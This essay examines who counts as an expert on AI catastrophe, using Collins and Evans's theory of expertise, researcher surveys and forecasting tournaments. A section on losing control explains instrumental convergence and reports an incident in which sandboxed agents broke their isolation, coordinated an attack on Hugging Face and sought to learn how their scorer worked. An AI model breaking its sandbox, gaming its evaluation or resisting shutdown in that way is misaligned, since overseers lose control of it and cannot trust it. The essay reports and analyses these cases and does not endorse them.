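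Applying this rule to machine learning authors without qualification would be too harsh. A chemist brings almost nothing to a dispute about AI catastrophe, but someone who trains neural networks can say whether a claim about how they learn is wrong. Many arguments about catastrophe depend on such claims. A machine learning author therefore has authority over some of the premises, but no special authority over the conclusion, which also depends on what companies, armies and governments do. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and say the respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect its course.

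Authorship also works as a kind of certificate, and some people with relevant experience lack it. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey think they probably reached too few staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. An engineer who has spent three years training the largest models but published nothing is like the Cumbrian farmers in having experience without a credential.

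Machine learning authors come closest to the core-set on whether AI can take over AI research and so set off an intelligence explosion, the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues modelled. They do this research every day and know which parts are routine. Respondents to the 2023 survey assessed the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Their median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

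In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy issued a working paper called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it, along with an update from the AI Futures Project whose title describes an explosion in 2027 as likely after all. Years of training models help someone judge whether AI R&D could plausibly be automated. They help much less in judging what would follow, or whether an explosion is likely in 2027, because both also depend on investors, the supply of chips and governments.

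### Distance and certainty

Collins and Evans expect certainty to grow with distance from the research, at least in the short term. If most machine learning authors are just outside the core-set on the question of AI catastrophe, the theory predicts that they will be more certain of the answer than the few people who study the question.

The surveys hardly test this, because they mostly record how likely people think a catastrophe is, not how sure they are of their estimate. Someone who answers 50% has no idea which way things will go, while someone who answers 1% is nearly certain that there will be no catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll that adapted the general question from the 2023 survey for the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with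 5% among AI researchers. These members of the public were much more worried than the researchers but, by this measure, less certain.

That comparison is weak in any case, since people who go to an event about AI and extinction are not typical of the public. The organisers also added a condition to the question, that AI development continue unimpeded, and asked it more than two years after the researchers had answered.

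Estimates from people of different professions are no easier to interpret. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would end humanity or its control of the future by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three professors of mathematics. A mathematician may have read about AI risk for years, so we can't tell from their job titles whether these professors are the confident outsiders they appear to be.

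Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 provide slightly better evidence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 nevertheless named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. If the companies are the core, the people nearest to it were readier to believe in dramatic change, unlike the cautious gravitational-wave physicists Collins studied. They may know something from working with unreleased models, or people who expect dramatic change may be more likely to join these companies. The 25 interviews cannot separate these explanations.

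Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. It admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, so selection is an obvious problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

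The press coverage fits Collins and Evans's account better than any of these estimates do. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines of January 2024 all said, in some form, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey had asked about severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, had given a chance of more than 10%. Readers who saw only the headline got a single number and could not tell that researchers disagreed. AI Impacts has tried to discourage similar reporting of its date forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single year and suggests saying that experts think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

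A deeper difficulty in applying the theory to AI catastrophe is that nobody knows where the bull's-eye is. With a disputed gravitational wave, one can list the laboratories that have looked for it. No laboratory has run the experiment that would show whether advanced AI destroys civilisation, so it is unclear whom to measure distance from. A fairer test would ask a narrower question, such as whether AI can automate a given kind of research. It would ask each respondent for a range as well as a best guess, and compare people who work on that question with people in neighbouring fields.

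### What a poll can be evidence of

In Collins and Evans's scheme, a survey belongs to the political phase, while specialists contribute to the technical phase by taking part in the work. Core-set members constantly answer each other's arguments and change their minds when they hear better ones. A survey respondent who writes "10%" gives no reasons for others to answer, and she cannot revise her number in response to theirs.

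AI Impacts does ask for some political opinions. In 2024 it asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace, and 34% a slower one. Seventy-two percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. A government may want to know this, as it may want to know what nurses think about hospitals, but a researcher's preference about the pace counts the same as anyone else's.

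A survey can still be evidence about the facts, and a government can use it without treating each respondent as an authority. If many people make independent errors, the errors tend to cancel, and the average may be more accurate than nearly all the individual guesses. This is a good argument, and nothing in Collins and Evans's theory refutes it, but its strength depends on whether the errors really are independent.

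If *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) people whose errors are independent. In the 2024 survey, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, their average would be only as accurate as that of about five independent people, and doubling the size of the survey would hardly improve it.

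Nobody knows the real correlation, but machine learning researchers read the same papers and have probably seen the results of earlier surveys. An experiment with language models may be an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers from a large range of models, which were asked the general question from the 2023 survey without access to the web. The models put the risk at 10%, the same as the researchers' median in the 2024 survey. Their training data presumably included published polls, in which case the thousands of answers add little to what the polls contained.

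Non-response is a separate problem. The reader who gave the 15% figure suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI had not bothered to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates, but worried and unworried people of the same age and country may still have replied at different rates. In 2024 about 760 people gave a chance of at least 10%. They make up half of those who answered the question but only about 4% of those invited, and the views of those who did not answer are unknown.

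The figure of 760 does not depend on that guess, however. It refutes the claim that only a handful of insiders, or only people ignorant of machine learning, take catastrophe seriously. Researchers can take it seriously without it being their main concern. Portfolio cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports similarly mixed views in a newer survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, but when asked about the main danger of the next ten years, the largest group (38%) chose malicious use by people.

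The commentator Richard Hanania draws a more sceptical conclusion from the 2024 answers, in which a quarter of researchers gave a chance of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, he argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that these experts cannot agree on anything. He is right that there is no consensus, but someone deciding whether to pay for precautions does not need one. Even a 1% chance of losing everything is worth spending a great deal to prevent, and one of his readers replied that 2% and 17% would justify very similar policies.

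Part of the spread may also be unrelated to machine learning. Another of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Two researchers could agree about the technology and still answer 1% and 25% because they disagree about politics. Extinction is a reflexive historical question, and the survey did not ask respondents to hold government behaviour fixed. If it had asked about several policies separately, as climate modellers do with emissions, readers could tell how much of the disagreement was technical.

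None of this measures how well AI researchers forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI researchers underestimated progress over 18 months but did better than forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. Predicting 18 months of AI progress is very different from predicting whether civilisation will survive.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

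Polls give every author's answer the same weight, but some researchers carry more weight than others in the public debate. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. All three clearly have contributory expertise in machine learning, yet they disagree about whether it endangers humanity.

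Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. That year he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton argues that a system with goals will tend to seek control, because control helps with almost any goal, and that there are few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. Bengio also fears systems that pursue goals of their own. LeCun did not sign the statement and has dismissed such fears. He has long argued that human-level intelligence requires a grasp of the physical world and an ability to plan that language models lack. He expects engineers to reach it by other methods and to build in objectives that keep the machines under control.

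Disagreement among researchers about AI risk does not mean that one side fails to understand the subject. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, defines an expert as someone whom a specialist group has socialised, whether or not that person is right. Two gravitational-wave physicists can therefore disagree fiercely and both be experts, although each may well accuse the other of incompetence. Collins even counts economists who predict inflation and unemployment as experts, despite the heated argument over whether their models work. On this definition Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all remain experts, even if AI turns out to be harmless and Hinton is wrong.

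Under this definition, an expert who holds an unpopular opinion is still an expert, but the definition doesn't help in choosing between experts who disagree. Counting two pioneers against one wouldn't settle the matter, because three people are too small a sample.

The prizes do not help either. In the same paper Collins describes three dimensions of expertise: how far a person has been exposed to a specialist group, how esoteric the specialism is, and individual accomplishment. A prize is strong evidence of accomplishment within the specialism the judges had in mind. All three men persisted with neural networks when many colleagues thought the approach a dead end, so that record is no reason to prefer Hinton's view to LeCun's, although their admirers sometimes take it as a reason to trust their later judgements too.

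Dividing their disagreement into separate questions is more useful. One, about machine learning, is whether language models can learn to plan or need a different design. All three have contributory expertise on this question, though anyone who has not trained a large model recently may have missed something, as Collins did with underground detectors. Experiments will probably settle much of it, which makes it Golem science. Even if LeCun is right that a different design is needed, Hinton could still be right about the danger, because that design might reach human-level intelligence.

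When a pioneer predicts that companies will cut corners under competition, or that governments will step in before anything terrible happens, he can claim at most referred expertise. He knows what original work in a difficult field involves, and he may have watched a large company from the inside. That experience is useful, but a scholar who has spent her career studying the regulation of dangerous industries knows more about how regulators behave.

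The same limit applies to arguments about biology. Some people who expect AI to destroy humanity suggest that it might design a virus and trick somebody into making it, or make it in an automated laboratory. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News put this to Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology. Xing doubted it, saying that the parts of a virus do not assemble themselves and that the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place. His training in both fields gives him a better claim to be heard on this step than a Turing Award would. His expertise does not settle what a much more capable system could do with a laboratory, and a virus is only one of the proposed routes to catastrophe.

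Hinton and LeCun disagree most about whether engineers can give a system more capable than themselves objectives that keep it under control. A pioneer's knowledge of how networks learn bears on this question, but a person can invent a training method without studying how a trained system might deceive its makers or resist correction. A pioneer speaks about control as a contributor only if he has done that research. Otherwise, however famous his work, he is applying experience from a neighbouring field.

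## AI safety researchers and the boundary of a field

The people who study how AI systems might deceive their makers or resist correction usually call their field AI safety. Some of them argue that they are the experts on AI risk and that most other AI researchers, however distinguished, are not. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), where he sorted people who doubt the danger into types, including "Wrong Experts". He argued that an AI researcher typically knows one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and that this does not make her an expert on safety, just as someone who knows all about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits. Yampolskiy also complained that people who would ignore a lawyer's opinion on cancer will listen to a web developer on AI safety,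 and that many commentators seem not to know the literature at all.

Collins and Evans would accept the general point, since they give scientists no special authority outside their own specialism. But the cement analogy assumes that a second body of expertise exists. Specialists in emergency exits can study real fires, whereas nobody can yet study an AI system far more capable than people, and Yampolskiy grants that the evidence about such systems is weaker as a result. He also defines sceptics as people who dismiss or doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". Few people join that community unless they already take the risk seriously, so its members would probably agree about the risk even if they had discovered nothing.

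### Field's survey

Severin Field (2025) tested a version of Yampolskiy's claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field gives an email address at Yampolskiy's university, quotes the passage about cybersecurity and sub-domain experts, and borrows Yampolskiy's categories of objection, so the two papers are not independent.

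Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety.

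| Safety term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
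| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. The share of respondents who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is 78% in the abstract and 77% in the body.

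Despite that agreement, 43% also said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Perhaps this group thought the risks deserved some attention, but less than they were getting. Answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers answering an open question about their worries showed little concern about existential risk.

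Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern is strong, which this figure doesn't support.

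A list of terms is also a crude test of what people know. In the survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the standard name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples. Many of them presumably do this in their work. Someone may likewise understand the argument behind instrumental convergence without knowing what safety researchers call it, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. An Imitation Game in which machine learning researchers posed as safety researchers would measure their understanding better.

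### Whether study produces concern

Field suspects that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, more study would produce more concern. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the research, while those who think the worry foolish seldom learn its vocabulary. Knowledge of the research would correlate with concern whether study led to concern or concern led to study.

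The way Field found his respondents could also have created part of the pattern. ERA fellows had chosen to work on AI safety, so they were likely both to know the terms and to be worried. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, and the safety researchers' average answers fit a group of only seven, none of whom can have agreed that people can always turn AI off. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, so the pattern may hold among other researchers, but it would be based on the answers of fewer than 20 people. Field acknowledges that people who already had strong opinions about AI safety may also have been more likely to reply.

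Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another was a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading, and none of the texts had a significant effect. This is slight evidence against the idea that study produces concern, but a few minutes of reading is much less than a course of study. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A better test would be to fill a safety course by lottery when it has more applicants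 than places, then survey all the applicants a year later.

The survey's most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could call them the wrong experts too. Yampolskiy lists the complaint that safety researchers don't write code among the "biased objections", although it has the same form as his own complaint about AI researchers.

### Choosing the field before the expert

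Both complaints depend on which field is relevant. Collins and Evans separate that question from who is good at the field, using a grid. Its columns divide mainstream fields such as astronomy from fringe fields such as astrology, and its rows divide expert practitioners from inexpert ones. An astronomer who cannot do astronomy and an excellent astrologer therefore fail for different reasons. Most of their paper is about the mainstream column, where they think official scientists often mistake experience-based experts for incompetents.

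Yampolskiy assumes that AI safety belongs in the mainstream column and argues that most AI researchers do not practice it. The critics he quotes called AI safety "pseudoscientific" and its practitioners "alchemists", which puts the whole field in the fringe column, however skilled its members are. Field's results cannot settle this disagreement, because knowing a subject's vocabulary shows only that someone has studied it. The insults do not settle it either, because experts also call opponents within their own field cranks.

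Collins and Evans offer little guidance on choosing the field beyond the test of continuity they applied to the sheep farmers. Under this test, an analyst asks whether fully skilled practitioners of a field could reasonably claim a place in the core-set for the decision at hand. The test also covers social ties. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field of cold fusion, was highly qualified and continued to believe in it, but Collins and Evans thought the field's social and intellectual networks no longer overlapped with those of mainstream science. They add that fields can gain or lose acceptance over time.

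Collins and Evans also drew on the philosopher Stephen Turner, whose *What is the Problem with Experts?* (2001) asked how experts' authority can be legitimate in a democracy and distinguished five types of expert by how they obtain it. In Collins and Evans's summary, physicists have authority with almost everyone because almost everyone believes that physics works. Theologians have it only among fellow believers, and new kinds of therapist attract their own followers. The last two types have an audience created for them, one by agencies that promote a new kind of expert and the other by bodies, such as government departments, that become specialist customers for one. Collins and Evans wrote mainly about experts like the physicists and could not fully justify this focus.

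AI safety includes several of Turner's types of expert. Some writers on AI risk have built up their own readership, fellowships such as ERA train and promote new researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that pays for their skills. None of this shows whether they are right, since a ministry can pay for bad advice as well as good. An official appointment is therefore weak evidence of expertise when it comes from an organisation set up to employ such experts.

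### How fringe science differs from mainstream science

Collins later returned to the choice between fields in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016), for which he and his colleagues interviewed 17 fringe physicists and attended their conferences. Many had doctorates or had once published in ordinary journals, and their papers looked so much like other physics papers that an official could not tell the two apart by reading them. Collins and his colleagues therefore looked for differences in how fringe scientists behave as a community.

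They describe mainstream science as needing both shared authority and individual originality, which are in tension. Six other traits mark a departure from mainstream science.

| Trait | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past its sell-by date | Mainstream scientists once argued about the claim but have lost interest | Parapsychology |
| Pathological individualism | Members prize lone brilliance and accept no collective authority | The Natural Philosophy Alliance, a society of dissident physicists |
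| Primarily oppositional | The main aim is to attack mainstream findings | Campaigns against relativity |
| Revolutionary intent | Members want to change what counts as science | Creationism |
| Counterfeit or norm-violating | Sponsors buy research to manufacture doubt | Tobacco and oil lobbies |
| Oblique orientation | Practitioners address the public instead of scientists | Astrology |

By these criteria, AI safety does not look much like fringe science. Machine learning researchers are still arguing about it, and safety researchers share concepts and build on one another's work. Most safety researchers do not oppose the findings of machine learning either, and they fear AI partly because they expect machine learning methods to succeed. The last trait fits better, since some of the best-known writing on AI risk is in popular books and scenarios aimed at the public and politicians. Collins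 and colleagues also treat personal blogs as a form of pathological individualism because nobody reviews them before publication. Safety researchers often publish important ideas as web essays, including the one from which Field took his definition of artificial general intelligence.

Safety researchers largely decide among themselves who belongs to their field. This does not count against them, because physicists do the same on arXiv, the server where they post papers before publication. Newcomers without a suitable affiliation or record need established users to endorse them, and arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as "the people we know and respect and the people they refer to us".

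Collins and colleagues found what they call marshy ground between the mainstream and the fringe. Their main example is the foundations of quantum theory, the study of what quantum mechanics implies about reality. For long periods physicists did not consider it respectable, and journals ignored or wrongly dismissed David Bohm's work. In the 1970s some people working on it in California also studied telepathy. Yet the historian David Kaiser credits this group with ideas that later proved valuable in quantum computing and cryptography, and many British universities now have research groups on the subject. Collins and colleagues count it as mainstream, though arXiv's moderators have moved some of its authors to a low-status section or excluded them. Collins and colleagues do not try to sort good work from bad on the marshy ground, a harder job that they leave to future research.

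### Measuring what models can do

Some kinds of AI safety research pass the test of continuity more easily than others, and METR's measurements pass it easily. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

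People outside METR do their own calculations with these results. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time of such horizons at roughly four months and said that, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. METR's own figure for the ordinary measure since 2024 had been 89 days, or about three months. The figures differ partly because they cover different success rates and periods. Specialists in a company, a government institute and a non-profit can still argue about them in the same terms, which the Cumbrian scientists and farmers never managed to do.

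METR's corrections to its own measurements are a better reason to trust them than their use by AI companies, since a company looking for investors may welcome a chart of rapid progress. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a fix that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its staff therefore have contributory expertise in measuring what models can do. But this expertise does not automatically extend to the claim that people will lose control of AI, because a time horizon does not show whether a model would obey its developers.

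### Arguments about losing control

The argument for that claim starts with developers building systems that pursue goals. A capable enough system will tend to avoid being switched off and to seek money, computing power and information, because these help with almost any goal. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. Developers cannot yet reliably check what goal a system is pursuing, and checking becomes harder as the system comes to understand more than they do. A system with the wrong goal might therefore take control and keep it.

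Researchers can test the early steps on existing models by checking whether a model resists being switched off or seeks access that its task does not require. The last step concerns systems that nobody has built. An incident in July 2026 shows how much evidence current systems can provide. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked.

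A safety researcher can say that instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, because the agents sought useful information outside their limits. A sceptic can answer that the agents hacked because OpenAI had set them to hack. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate to break the limits their developer sets. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take control from people permanently, or that it would succeed.

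Defenders of the long-run argument can still claim a place in the mainstream. Physicists have spent decades on quantum foundations without experiments that settle every dispute, and some string theorists argue that their claims should not need observational support at all. Safety researchers also use methods that other AI researchers understand. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), presented by Russell and three colleagues at one of the main AI conferences, models a robot that can prevent a person from switching it off. It shows that a robot uncertain about what the person wants can have a reason to let the person switch it off, since the robot can learn about its goal from that decision. An economist or a machine learning researcher can check that reasoning and challenge its assumptions. Outsiders have also begun to examine the broader argument, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did in *AI going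 rogue?*, a review in a scholarly journal of the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI. The long-run argument therefore has at least some of the continuity that Collins and Evans ask for.

A critic could describe the same researchers as a school with its own adherents, closer to Turner's theologians than to his physicists. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 at an institute devoted to such questions, and 20 years later few of Field's respondents knew it well. Members of a school learn its concepts from one another, treat agreement among themselves as scientific consensus, and dismiss outsiders for not having read the main works. They may well be right that outsiders haven't read them, but that doesn't show that the school's claims are true, just as an atheist's unfamiliarity with theology doesn't show that God exists.

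The critic's more serious complaint is that good behaviour may never count against the argument. When a model behaves well, a believer can say that it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, or that it is only pretending. Either answer could be true, but someone who always gives one of them cannot learn anything from the model's good behaviour.

On balance, the early steps of the argument for AI risk fall within the field's expertise, and the last step does so less clearly. Safety researchers have contributory expertise on how present models deceive their testers and how to catch them, provided they do that research. They also know the long-run argument and the objections to it better than most people, so anyone assessing it should consult them. But nobody has yet tried to control a system far more capable than people. On that question their expertise is in the arguments, and an outsider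 can point out a mistaken premise without having read the rest of their work. The field would have a stronger claim to be a science if its researchers said in advance what they expect the next models to do and which results would make them less worried.

### Employers and funders

Yampolskiy thinks AI developers have an unquestionable conflict of interest when they judge the dangers of their own products. He compares them with tobacco companies and quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. The same suspicion applies to safety researchers at those companies. Researchers outside the companies may have an interest in the risk appearing large, since funders have less reason to pay for work on a small one.

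Employment affects what researchers can see and publish. Safety staff at a company can study models before release, experience that outsiders lack. But their employer may control what they publish, so their silence about a model is hard to interpret. Outside groups depend on companies for access. METR could hardly have examined the reasoning of OpenAI's agents without records that OpenAI held, and a company that disliked one investigation could refuse the next. It makes sense to give more weight to results that another group can repeat than to reassurance or alarm based on unpublished tests.

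Agreement among organisations is less informative when they share a funder. If one foundation funds five organisations and would drop any that disagreed, their agreement provides little more evidence than one opinion. Agreement is also less informative when several groups recruit from the same training programme.

Field's survey is a small example. The ERA fellowship funded it, and ERA fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field discloses both facts and gives enough detail for a reader to work out, without guessing at anyone's motives, that the safety group had about seven people and that the 21% in the abstract is wrong.

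## Forecasters and the skill of judging between experts

A minister who can't tell which AI specialists to believe might turn to people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored the forecasts and found that some volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest. They called the best of them superforecasters. Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts the same questions about AI to superforecasters and to specialists.

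### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran until the end of October. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and most of the others in dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first gave their forecasts privately, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team read the other teams' forecasts. Everyone had to explain their forecasts, and together they wrote more than five million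 words. The institute paid prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations useful.

The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Karger gave the medians from the first stage, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gave the final medians.

| Group | AI causes extinction by 2100 (first stage) | AI causes extinction by 2100 (final) | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 (final) |
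|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% | 12% |

The specialists halved their estimate, but they still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger was reluctant to attribute even that change to the discussions, because AI was in the news at the time and the forecasts were not independent. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months.

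They would have expected people who were methodically weighing clues about the future to change their views more. They thought the lack of change made more sense if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

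Participants gave more mundane explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one recalled waiting more than a week for teammates to reply, by which time he had forgotten the details of the question. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated matters in comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

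The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller, more intensive version with 22 people. It reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Karger estimated that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He thought they understood each other's arguments by the end, yet they hardly converged. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

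The two groups agreed more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work. The concerned group put the chance of some AI disaster within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

### What had happened by 2025

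Three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
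| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of test scores between 2021 and 2023. Paid superforecasters missed by the widest margin, and Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus were the most accurate.

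The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the tournament's questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but only AI advanced quickly enough to make the experts' forecasts more accurate. Their better results on AI may reflect knowledge of AI, or a general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly.

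Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

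### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her questions.

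Because the score squares the error, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero, its minimum, when *p* = *q*.

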